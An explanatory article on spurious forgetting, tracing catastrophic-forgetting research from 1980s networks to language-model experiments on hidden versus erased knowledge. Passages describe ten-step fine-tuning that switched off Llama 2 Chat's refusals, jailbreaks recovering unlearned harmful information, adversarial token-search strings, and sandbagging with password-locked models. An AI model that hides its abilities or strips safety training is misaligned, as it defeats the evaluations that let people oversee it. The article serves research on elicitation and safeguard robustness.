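# Spurious forgetting and the rapid recovery of capabilities suppressed by fine-tuning

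## Fine-tuning, forgetting, and knowledge that is stored but not used

Before releasing a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, narrower set of data. The model often comes out worse at things it did well before. Sometimes the old performance returns after brief retraining on a few old examples, or with just a different prompt, so in those cases fine-tuning cannot have erased the knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, follow earlier work in calling this apparent loss spurious forgetting.

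Whether fine-tuning erases knowledge or only hides it matters in practice. A developer has to teach erased knowledge again from the beginning, but only has to make hidden knowledge accessible again. The distinction also matters when testing a model for a dangerous skill, because a low score could mean that the skill is hidden rather than absent.

### Training a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer uses its own weights to change that list before passing it to the layer above. After the last layer, a final step turns the hidden state into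 one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 5, a wrong answer has a logit of 4, and no other candidate comes close. The correct answer gets about 73% of the probability and the wrong one about 27%. Adding 2 to the wrong answer's logit reverses the split. A model that always gives its top answer will now be wrong, although the correct answer still scores far above every other candidate except that one. Accuracy records the change from right to wrong but not the correct answer's high score.

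Pretraining sets the weights in the first place. The model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and the training program measures the error, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The program then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. One such adjustment is a gradient step:

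new w = old w − ε × ∂E/∂w

E is the error, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The rule uses only the examples in the current batch, so nothing in it preserves what the same weights were doing for other inputs.

Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights and comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example questions with good answers, called demonstrations, and each gradient step makes the tokens of the good answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more probable. The developer has to be able to grade answers but doesn't have to write them. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails and gets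 the same reward of zero, training has no basis for making one answer more probable than another.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In the late 1980s, psychologists using small neural networks to model human memory ran into problems with this kind of training. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 (1+1 through 1+9 and 2+1 through 9+1) until it made no mistakes. They then trained it on the sums that include a 2, without going back to the ones. Within five rounds of training on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they fell to 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the decade of work that followed.

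People do not forget this suddenly. In experiments by Barnes and Underwood in the 1950s, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded only gradually. Sudden forgetting in networks became known as catastrophic forgetting. The term now covers any sharp fall in performance on old tasks when a network trains on new ones, whatever the cause, but the early literature described it as erasure. In French's summary, the new learning "suddenly and completely erased a network's knowledge".

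That reading was reasonable, because a network of this type stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, with no separate place where an old sum could stay untouched. French describes learning as a search through all possible weight settings. The network finds a setting that solves the old problems, then moves to another that solves the new ones but may be useless for the old. Even a small move can be enough to cause this, because the space of settings has what French calls "weight cliffs". If the knowledge was the weights, and the weights had changed, it was hard to see how the old knowledge could still be there.

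The method of measurement had the same effect. The first studies presented each old input and checked whether every output unit came within 0.5 of its correct value. If any unit fell outside that margin, the pattern counted as forgotten, whether the network had narrowly missed or had never seen the pattern.

### Savings in relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who founded the experimental study of memory, had faced the same difficulty with people a century earlier. Someone either can recite a poem or cannot, so recitation cannot separate a poem that is half lost from one that is wholly lost. The remedy that Ebbinghaus proposed in *Memory* (1885) was to learn the poem again. Suppose that half a year after learning it a person can recall only scattered fragments. If the second learning takes less time than the first, and less time than a similar poem of equal length would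 take, then something of the first learning must have survived. The measure, savings, is the share of the original work that the learner no longer has to do:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Ebbinghaus tested his own memory with lists of 13 nonsense syllables. In each of 163 double tests, he learned a group of lists until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and relearned them to the same standard. Relearning took 58% less work than the original learning after 19 minutes, about a third less after a day, and a fifth less after a month. The exact figures come from one man and one kind of material, but a simple recall test cannot measure the savings that remained after a month.

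Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied the idea to the arithmetic network. They rebuilt it with 16 sums in each set and no sum in both, and got the same collapse. After five passes through the twos, the network solved an average of 2.8 of the 16 ones. In a second experiment, they trained the network on the twos for 40 passes, then retrained it on the ones mixed with new sums involving three. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five.

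That jump is weak evidence of hidden knowledge by itself, because over the first five passes the network did about as well on the threes, which it could not have been remembering. A network that has already learned two sets of sums may pick up any third set quickly. Over the first 25 passes, however, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, although a fresh network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily. This is better evidence, and it shows that the network had retained something from the old sums, though less than the rebound to 86% suggests. Any claim that a model has "recovered" an ability needs a baseline for how fast the same model learns comparable material that is new to it.

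Hetherington and Seidenberg also found that when they slowly phased out the old sums while phasing in new ones, the network still solved 91% of the old sums 35 passes after it had last trained on them. Mixing old data into new training is now called replay.

Savings do not always appear. French notes that later work found networks whose forgetting was not "shallow" in this way, and describes an animal experiment with a similar outcome. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again, and they switched back to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8. One reasonable interpretation, according to French, is that the 8-second training had erased what the rats first learned. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them.

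### Available and accessible

Relearning is an awkward test of whether knowledge is still stored, because it also adds knowledge. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, avoided this problem by keeping the learning the same and varying only the recall test. They played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, such as "weapons" and then "bomb, cannon". Afterwards, half the students wrote down the words they remembered on numbered blank lines. The other half got a sheet with the category names printed on it.

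Up to that moment both halves had gone through the same procedure, so any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval, not from what they had stored. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students who saw the category names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. The gap was smaller for shorter lists and for lists with more words in each category, and on one of the nine lists it was not statistically significant. Lucky guesses do not explain the gap. On the list where it was smallest but still significant, students who saw the names recalled about three more words than the others, and guessing from the category would account for only 0.16 of those three words.

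Tulving and Pearlstone called information available if it is in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the test conditions. They accepted that some words might have decayed or been erased, but argued that failing to recall a word does not prove it is gone, because a stronger cue might still bring it out. Successful recall does show that the word was stored, provided the cue did not give it away.

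### Relearning a part and regaining the rest

The closest forerunner of the language-model experiments is Hinton and Plaut's *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), published two years before McCloskey and Cohen's paper. Hinton and Plaut trained a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units on 100 associations, each pairing two random strings of ten zeros and ones. After the network had learned them perfectly, they trained it on 5 new associations without rehearsing the old ones, which made its recall of the original 100 less accurate. They then retrained it on only some of the 100 and tracked its performance on the rest.

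Early in retraining, the associations that the network did not see again improved almost as much as those it did, even when the retraining covered only 10 of the 100. Because the pairings were random, the network could not have inferred the other 90 from those 10, so the improvement had to come from information still stored in the weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg's retraining, by contrast, had shown the network every old sum again, so they needed the threes for comparison.

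Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each association is spread over many connections, and each connection serves many associations. Retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back toward the values they had before the interference, and this helps every pair that depended on those values. For a simplified network, with no hidden layer and with random noise added to its weights, they calculated how much one retrained pair helps another, as a fraction of what direct retraining would achieve. If the first input has a units switched on, the second has b, and they have c in common, the expected fraction is

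c² / (a × b)

If each unit is on half the time, this comes to about 0.25. If the network retrains on 50 of its 100 associations, each of the other 50 receives 50 pushes of 0.25, or 12.5 in total. Each retrained association receives a push of 1 from its own retraining and 49 pushes of 0.25 from the others, or 13.25 in total. The associations left out of retraining therefore initially improve 94% as fast as the retrained ones.

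The paper's main proposal was to give every connection a second, fast-changing weight so that a network could temporarily restore old memories without harming new ones. According to the paper, the effect also occurs with ordinary weights. It weakens as retraining continues. It is also unclear how far the calculation applies to a language model, where the disturbance comes from a particular fine-tuning task and looks nothing like random noise.

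### The question for language models

Both procedures have counterparts today. Rewording a prompt can help a model as the printed category names helped the students, and a researcher can retrain a fine-tuned model on part of an old task and test it on the rest. These are methods of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it is already capable of. They would also help against sandbagging, or performing below one's true ability on a test, which in the strict sense must be deliberate. To test these methods, researchers have built password-locked models, which are designed to hide a skill.

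When a model's performance falls after fine-tuning, the knowledge behind it may have been erased or only hidden. As Palit and colleagues point out, accuracy at a single point in training cannot show which has happened, so other evidence is needed.

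## Spurious forgetting and the experiment that defined it

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They were studying sequential fine-tuning, which trains a model on one task after another without returning to the earlier data. Old skills sometimes disappeared after a handful of training steps on a new task. The researchers found it implausible that so little training could erase what thousands of examples had taught, so they tried to recover the skills. When that worked, they built an experiment in which they controlled every fact the model had seen.

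### What the term means

Spurious forgetting is a fall in performance on an old task while the knowledge the task needs is still stored in the model. According to Zheng and colleagues, what the model has lost in such a case is task alignment, its readiness to apply stored knowledge in the form a task asks for. (This has nothing to do with alignment to human values.) They put the idea as a formula:

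Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge

This cannot be a literal sum. If alignment and knowledge each contributed up to 50 points out of 100, a model that had mastered the question format but had no facts about the people in the questions would score 50, although it could only guess. So would a model that had all the facts but could not turn any of them into an answer. A product comes closer, because it is zero whenever either factor is zero. But the paper never quantifies task alignment, so the formula works better as shorthand for the claim that a model needs both. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) also criticizes the original work for treating task alignment only qualitatively, and proposes scores from 0 to 1 for how far into an answer the alignment lasts.

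"Knowledge" here means only the connection between a person and one of that person's attributes, such as a birthday. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues add that a model has acquired such a connection if and only if it can use it to answer questions. Taken strictly, this would eliminate the distinction they want to draw, since a model that couldn't answer would by definition lack the knowledge. Their formal definition avoids the problem by allowing some retraining before the test.

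The definition involves three datasets and three models. Training on dataset A produces model M_A. Fine-tuning M_A on dataset B, which has no knowledge in common with A, produces M_B. Fine-tuning M_B on a third dataset, A′, which has no knowledge in common with A or B, produces M_A′. If L(M) is the average error of model M on questions about A, forgetting is spurious when two conditions hold:

L(M_B) ≫ L(M_A)

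L(M_A′) = L(M_A)

The first condition means that fine-tuning on B made the model much worse at task A. The second means that training on A′ brought the error back to its old level. Because A′ contains none of the knowledge in A, training on it cannot have restored that knowledge, which must still have been in M_B.

The definition is looser in some places and stricter in others than the experiment needs. It sets no threshold for "much worse", yet it requires the error to return exactly to its old level. Real models rarely recover that precisely, so in practice the equals sign must be read as "nearly equal". The definition also doesn't require A′ to resemble A in form, whereas in the experiment they are two halves of the same task. Retraining on a different kind of task, such as translation, would be an odd way to restore a model's answers about birthdays.

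### A model that has only ever read about invented people

Zheng and colleagues say they used invented facts because the content of a "new" fine-tuning task may already have appeared in an ordinary language model's pretraining data, and two fine-tuning tasks may share content. They followed a procedure by Allen-Zhu and Li to create 200,000 fictional people, each with a unique three-part name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where the employer is based.

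A program drew each person's attributes at random from fixed lists of 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies, with birthdays spread over 200 years. The employer's city follows from the company, but all the other attributes are drawn independently, so someone born in 1900 can work for a company founded in 2000. Facts about one person don't help a model infer facts about another, except by showing which city goes with which company.

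The model started with random weights and went through three stages of training.

The model was pretrained for 80,000 gradient steps on biographies of the first 100,000 people. Each person had five short biographies of six sentences, one for each attribute. The wording of each sentence came from one of 50 templates for that attribute, as in "Curtis Chase Emley recognizes his birth anniversary on May 28, 1952."

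In the next stage, Task 0, the model learned to answer questions about people it had already read about, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" The paper's main text describes these as questions about the same people as in pretraining, but according to an appendix, the training questions covered only the first 50,000 of them.

Finally, in Task 1, the model trained on the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people, with no further training on the earlier questions. Both question stages ran for 62,500 steps at a learning rate 1/200 of the initial pretraining rate.

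This order separates learning the form of a task from learning facts. The model has already been trained on every fact it needs for Task 0, so the questions only have to teach it how to retrieve them. Leaving half of the people out of the training questions makes this testable. If the model can also answer questions about them, it has learned a general way to retrieve facts and has not merely memorised the answers it was trained on. Task 1 also has to teach new facts, because the model has not been trained on biographies of the people in that task and can learn about them only from the questions and answers.

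### The collapse and the recovery test

Task 0 accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of Task 1, then rose slowly to about 20%. Each step used a batch of 48 question-and-answer pairs, so those 150 steps covered 7,200 of Task 1's 120,000 pairs. The model lost most of its ability to answer the old questions after seeing less than a tenth of the new facts. If new facts had been replacing old ones, Task 0 accuracy should have fallen gradually as the model learned more new facts.

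To find out whether the old facts were still stored, Zheng and colleagues used a recovery test. They saved copies of the model throughout pretraining, Task 0 and Task 1. They then fine-tuned each copy for one pass through half of the Task 0 data and tested it on the other half.

The recovered accuracy stayed close to 100% throughout the first 150 steps of Task 1, while ordinary accuracy collapsed. By the end of Task 1, it had fallen only to 96%.

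As in Hinton and Plaut's experiment with random pairings, the retraining cannot have supplied the answers on the test. The one exception is the employer's city, since retraining can teach the model which city goes with which company, but the model still has to know where the person works. A model that had learned the possible answers but nothing about the people in the test would get 1% or less on five of the six questions. The employer's city is easier to guess because many large companies share a city, but guessing can't bring the average near 96%.

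By the end of Task 1, recovered accuracy had fallen by about four points, a slightly less clean result than at step 150. This does not quite meet the formal definition of spurious forgetting, which requires full recovery. The idea applies more naturally to individual facts. Most of the old facts were still there and easy to restore, while a few were either damaged or needed more retraining to recover.

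Exactly what the model had lost is less obvious. Task 0 and Task 1 use the same six questions in the same format, so the model did not have to switch to a new kind of answer. "Task alignment" must therefore include whatever connects a question about a person to the fact stored about that person, as well as the form of the answer. Zheng and colleagues hold that the two tasks lead the model to different alignments, and they link the early collapse to changes in the model's weights, especially in the lower layers. The recovery test is evidence that the facts were stored, but it cannot confirm this explanation of what blocked access to them.

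### Half the old data is not a handful

The recovery test used half of the Task 0 data, although Zheng and colleagues say in their conference slides that performance recovers with "a small amount of Task 0 data". Even if Task 0 covered only 50,000 people, half of the data would be 150,000 question-and-answer pairs about 25,000 people. At the batch size used in the rest of the fine-tuning, one pass through those pairs would take 3,125 steps, about twenty times as long as the collapse. If Task 0 covered all 100,000 people, all of these figures would double.

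The amount of retraining weakens the impression that access to the old facts was easy to restore, but not the conclusion that they were stored, because no number of questions about one person will reveal another person's birthday. The retraining came to only 5% to 10% of the original Task 0 training, but part of it may have taught the model again how to answer questions. A model fresh from pretraining, which had read the biographies but never practised answering questions, might do almost as well after the same retraining. Measuring how much of the old task alignment had survived would require comparing the two models, as Ebbinghaus compared relearning with first learning. Showing that a handful of examples is enough would also require repeating the test with smaller and smaller retraining sets.

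### Two curves, two measures

The graph that made the result well known plots two different measures. The curve that collapses shows what the paper calls soft first-token accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct first token of the answer. The curve that recovers shows exact-match accuracy, for which the model picks the most probable token at each step and the answer counts only if every token is right.

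The difference could distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose the model gives the correct first token a probability of 40% and no other token more than 30%. Soft accuracy is then 0.4, although the model's most likely token is still the correct one. Some of the apparent collapse could therefore be a loss of confidence in answers that were still correct. On the other hand, the first token is often easy to guess. Of the 300 universities, 115 have names that begin with "University of", so a model with no knowledge of the person can guess the first word correctly more than a third of the time. A birthday begins with one of only twelve months.

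Another result in the paper allows a fairer comparison. When Zheng and colleagues compare methods of preventing forgetting, they report a Task 0 accuracy of 11% after ordinary sequential fine-tuning, and they state that they use exact match on this dataset unless they note otherwise. On the same measure, the model scored 11% at the end of Task 1 without retraining and 96% with it. This gap is wider than the one on the graph, where the lower curve ends at about 20%. The paper gives no comparable number for step 150, so it is less certain how far accuracy had fallen by then than how quickly it fell.

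### Changing the conditions

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues report four further sets of experiments on the invented people. The first steps of fine-tuning might disrupt the model because they are too large for weights that had settled during earlier training, so the researchers repeated the experiment with several learning rates and two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the optimizer in the main experiment, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, while SGD is close to the plain gradient step.

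| Optimizer | Learning rate | Steps before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.000005 | about 200 |
| AdamW | 0.000001 | about 600 |
| AdamW | 0.0000005 | about 1,000 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | about 3,000 |
| SGD | 0.00005 | about 6,000 |

Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With SGD, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps before the collapse, as expected if it happens once training has moved the weights a certain distance. The relation was looser with AdamW, where a learning rate ten times smaller delayed the collapse by a factor of five. A sudden disruption in the first few steps is a poor explanation for a collapse that can take thousands of steps. The figure of "150 steps" is also specific to one optimizer and one learning rate.

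Another set of experiments extended the sequence to five tasks, each with 20,000 new people. Spurious forgetting also occurred in the later tasks, so it is not limited to the first switch from familiar people to new ones.

The number of new people mattered more. With only 20 or 200 people in each task, there was little forgetting of any kind, and forgetting increased as the number rose. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model which already knows 100,000 people can learn a few more through small weight changes that don't disturb the old task much. If they are right, the collapse depends on how demanding the new task is for the model, and a short fine-tuning run on a small dataset won't necessarily cause it.

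They also changed the question format. After the usual Task 0, the model learned to answer double questions about 20,000 new people, such as a person's birth date and birth city together, with a marker between the two answers. Spurious forgetting occurred here too, so it does not require the two tasks to have identical formats, although double questions about the same attributes still closely resemble the original task.

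None of these variations addresses the amount of retraining, and all of them use the same invented people. The invented facts make the main result convincing, but they also limit how far it generalizes. Each is a short, isolated answer attached to a unique name, and each appeared in training in several wordings. An ordinary model's facts and skills depend on one another in many ways, and some may have appeared in its training only once. Even with invented biographies, Palit and colleagues later found that whether fine-tuning hides the old facts or steadily erases them depends on what the new facts are.

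### Refusals and test scores in existing models

Zheng and colleagues had first seen the effect in two models trained on real text. The more striking case was Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. Such safety training typically involves more than 100,000 examples. The model initially refused every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, but after ten gradient steps on ten examples it refused almost none.

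To reverse the change, they paired each of ten harmful instructions from a different collection with a refusal that the original model had written. After ten training passes through these pairs, the model again refused about 99% of the AdvBench instructions.

The Llama 2 case is good evidence that a few examples can switch refusals off and on again, but weaker evidence that the original safety training remained intact in between. The argument that it did is that ten examples could not have replaced 100,000 if the model had been starting from nothing. But unlike knowing birthdays, refusing takes much the same few sentences whatever the request, so ten examples can contain nearly everything a model needs to pass this test. A better comparison would be a similar model without any safety training, given the same ten refusals. If it learned to refuse almost as quickly, the rapid return in Llama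 2 would be little evidence of what had survived. The measure also counts only refusals of harmful instructions, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would score close to 100% too.

The other case is in some ways stronger, because nobody retrained the model on the old tasks. TRACE is a benchmark in which a model learns eight tasks in a fixed order and is tested on all the earlier ones after each. Zheng and colleagues ran it with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a later Meta model, and reproduced a pattern that the TRACE paper had already reported. The table follows three of the eight tasks: identifying the stance of Chinese social-media posts, judging whether statements about US monetary policy favour higher or lower interest rates, and answering school science questions.

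| After training on | Chinese posts (%) | Monetary policy (%) | School science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese posts | 56.6 | – | – |
| 2. Monetary policy | 37.9 | 71.3 | – |
| 3. Meeting summaries | 36.5 | 29.8 | – |
| 4. Python code | 44.1 | 37.1 | – |
| 5. School science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| 6. Arithmetic, first set | 41.8 | 62.4 | 24.5 |
| 7. Arithmetic, second set | 43.3 | 66.6 | 22.4 |
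| 8. Simplifying Swiss news | 45.9 | 56.4 | 23.9 |

After the science task, the scores on the first two tasks dropped to zero. After the next task, arithmetic, the monetary-policy score was back at 62%. Arithmetic problems do not teach a model to interpret a central banker's speech, so the model must have still had the ability when its score was zero. The zeros are also evidence for this. A model choosing labels at random would get some right, so a score of exactly zero suggests that its answers were no longer in a form the scoring program accepted.

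Neither score returned to its original level, though. The science score, by contrast, fell from 59% to about 24% as soon as the model moved on to arithmetic and stayed there through two more tasks. It is unclear from the scores in the table whether the model lost some of what it had learned about answering science questions or whether none of the later tasks happened to restore access to it.

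## How to tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge

Researchers test whether a model has lost its knowledge of an old task or only stopped using it by changing the prompt, looking for the answer in the model's hidden states, or briefly retraining the model, as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented people. These methods can reveal knowledge that an ordinary test misses, but they can also supply some of that knowledge, because a new prompt may contain a hint and the other two methods involve training on correct answers.

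### Changing the prompt

A new prompt does not change the fine-tuned model's weights, so it can cue recall as the category names did in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, provided it does not give away the answer.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a model first infers which task a prompt poses and then applies the matching ability. Under this "task inference" hypothesis, fine-tuning biases the inference toward tasks like those the model was just trained on. A prompt that used to work can then stop working because the model applies a newer ability, while the old one remains intact.

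*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the hypothesis and reports an error that fits it. A model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then learned to sort questions from Yahoo by topic. When it was given a pair of sentences again, it answered "Health and Wellness", which is a Yahoo topic. This suggests that the model was no longer attempting the old task.

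To test whether the old abilities were still there, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights on 15 text-classification tasks in sequence. The training answers included rationales, short explanations written by a larger model. After the last task, they gave each model the opening words of the correct rationale for a question from an earlier task and let it continue. Accuracy rose as the models received more of the rationale, and with enough of it returned to its earlier level.

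The opening words might have contained the answer, so Sun and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4o, whether a reader could get the answer from the opening alone. The table combines the two sets of results for two tasks about pairs of sentences.

| Model | Share of the rationale needed for full recovery | Openings of that length that did not give the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 75.5% |
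| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 80% | not measured |

Full recovery is therefore weak evidence, especially for the smaller models. Openings of 20% were much safer because about 95% of them did not reveal the answer. With these, the 7B and 13B models recovered part of their old performance, which is better evidence of hidden knowledge, but only for the part they recovered.

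In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues searched automatically for a string of tokens to add to the instruction. The search method came from research on making chatbots comply with harmful requests. It swaps tokens one at a time and keeps the swaps that make a target text more probable, in this case the correct answer or the first fifth of a good rationale. The resulting strings look like gibberish ("! ! Cons ! > nation ! April"), but when they were added, the models correctly answered over 90% of a sample of questions that they had got right before the later training and wrong after it.

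Sun and colleagues call this direct evidence that the models had not forgotten, but they ran a separate search for each question, steering the model toward text they already knew was correct. If a question has three possible answers, trying strings until the right answer appears would also work on a model that guesses at random. A good control would be to search for strings that produce a particular wrong answer, or to run the same search on a model that had never learned the task, but the paper reports neither. If those searches succeeded just as often, the 90% figure would be weak evidence of memory.

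Another of the paper's measurements adds to the doubt, because the added strings restored the right answer but not much of the reasoning that used to lead to it. Sun and colleagues compared the models' new rationales with those written before forgetting, scoring the overlap in word sequences from 0 to 1. On one of the sentence-pair tasks, after forgetting, the model scored 0.28 without an added string and 0.29 with one, compared with 0.44 after replay.

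The test would be more convincing if it used the same rewording, fixed in advance, for every question, as Tulving and Pearlstone did with their printed sheets. A failure would still be little evidence that the knowledge was lost, as with the students' recall.

### Reading hidden states with a linear probe

Another approach is to examine the model's hidden states instead of its answers. Researchers run examples of the old task through the model with its weights frozen and record the hidden state at some layer. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each possible answer by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight and adding the results. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden states must still differ in a way that separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

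*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) explains the appeal of this method with a thought experiment. Suppose training shuffled the order of the numbers in a network's last hidden layer. The output layer's weights would still fit the old order, so its answers would be useless and an ordinary test would show complete forgetting. But no information would be lost, so a probe could learn the new order and get everything right.

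Their experiments with image classifiers gave a similar result. They divided a standard collection of photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each and trained a network on one task after another. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% at the start to 20.8% after the tenth task. A probe on the final network's hidden layers reached 64.8% on the first task, so most of the fall must have come from the network's failure to use information those layers still held.

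A probe's score can overstate how much the network kept. In another version of the experiment, with the data arriving as a stream, the network scored 18.6% on the first task right after learning it and 12.2% at the end. The probe scored 39.8% at the end, more than twice the network's best score, so the network can't have retained all of that performance from the first task. Some of the surplus probably comes from the probe's own training, and some from general visual features that the network learned during the nine later tasks. A fairer estimate of what survived would subtract the score of the same probe on a network trained only on the later tasks.

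Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, give names to the two measurements. If A is the network's accuracy on an old task and P is the accuracy of a probe, then:

shallow forgetting = A(now) − A(just after learning the task)

deep forgetting = P(now) − P(just after learning the task)

In the experiments, replaying even a small number of old images prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting disappeared only when the network replayed nearly all of the old data. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

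Their theory also explains how a network can fail to use information that a probe finds easily. Like a probe, the output layer has one set of weights for each class and responds only to differences in the hidden state that those weights pick up. Late in training, the hidden states of each current class cluster tightly, and the output weights line up with the cluster centres. Without replay, the old classes drift into directions that have no effect on the output. They may still differ from each other in those directions, and a probe can use these differences because it learns new weights.

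The remaining signal can also fade under weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In the theory, each step multiplies the average position of an old class in those ignored directions by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which Lanzillotta and colleagues use in some experiments, the signal would halve about every 69,000 steps.

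When only a few old images are stored for replay, they bunch together so tightly that many boundaries would separate them perfectly, and nothing in training favors one that also fits the thousands of old images the network no longer sees. The probe has an advantage because it trains on the old task's data.

All of these experiments use image classifiers, in which the probe replaces the final layer. In a language model, a probe may read a hidden state that dozens of layers have yet to process. Its success shows that someone with labelled examples can extract the answer from that state, but it doesn't show that the later layers can.

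Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still has. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, a method that scrambles a model's hidden states when a prompt concerns a harmful topic. Probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, yet people can still extract the harmful information with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The weights can hold a fact that does not show up in the hidden states for a particular prompt.

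Some researchers change the hidden states instead of only reading them. *Representational Inertia* (2026) copies the original model's hidden states into the treated model partway through its computation. With RMU, copying them in at layer 6 restored the original accuracy, even though they still had to pass through two layers that RMU had altered, so the treated model's later layers can still turn such states into answers. As the paper acknowledges, this does not show that the treated model kept the knowledge, because the original model may have supplied it.

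### Retraining the model

Retraining is the most powerful of these methods because it changes the weights, but that also makes it the easiest to mistake for teaching the model something new. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call it reverse fine-tuning. They train a model on a task, fine-tune it on something else until the first ability seems to be gone, then train it on the original task again to see how fast the ability returns.

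In one experiment, Jain and colleagues took a small model that had learned to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b*. The fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could solve the new task by counting the *a*s and adding one. It stopped counting *a* correctly, but when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability. Jain and colleagues call a small change like this, on top of an otherwise intact ability, a wrapper. They used the old task to choose which neurons to remove, but deleting neurons seems unlikely to have taught the model to count.

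The retraining results were less dramatic. A model that had often practised counting *b* in pretraining regained its ability to count *a* after 100 to 1,000 steps, while one that had rarely done so needed about 3,000. For comparison, Jain and colleagues taught a model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining to count *a*. This took about 4,500 steps and worked perfectly only at the higher of two learning rates. In the hardest case, then, having once known how to count *a* reduced the number of steps needed by about a third.

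Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write simple stories. The models had learned to write plot twists in pretraining and were then fine-tuned in several ways to stop. A control model was pretrained on stories without twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the models that had originally learned twists included them in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control.

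This comparison makes the retraining look more effective than it was, because four of the six fine-tuned models were still writing twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before it began. Only two models started from the same 12% as the control.

| Steps of retraining | Once wrote twists, higher learning rate | Once wrote twists, lower learning rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
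| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

These two did relearn faster, most clearly at 300 steps. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so a researcher who checked only then would have found no sign of retained ability. The exact numbers may also be imprecise, because every percentage in this table is a rounded multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from as few as 16 stories. The gap between 44% and 31% would then be a difference of two stories.

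### Testing on facts that were not in the retraining

Every story with a twist teaches a model something about writing twists, so interpreting these results requires a control. Unrelated facts allow a cleaner test, because learning some of them doesn't teach a model the others. Deeb and Roger built such a test to examine machine unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. If knowledge often survives deliberate attempts to remove it, it is easier to believe that it also survives fine-tuning for another purpose.

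Their procedure works in four steps:

1. Choose a set of facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of various historical events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

This is a recovery test, with 628 questions for the retraining and 157 for the test. Deeb and Roger used the Llama 3 8B model and tried three unlearning methods. One trained the model to make the facts less probable, one trained it on wrong answers, and the third was RMU. The unlearning used ordinary sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on a single format. They summarised the outcome as a ratio:

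recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

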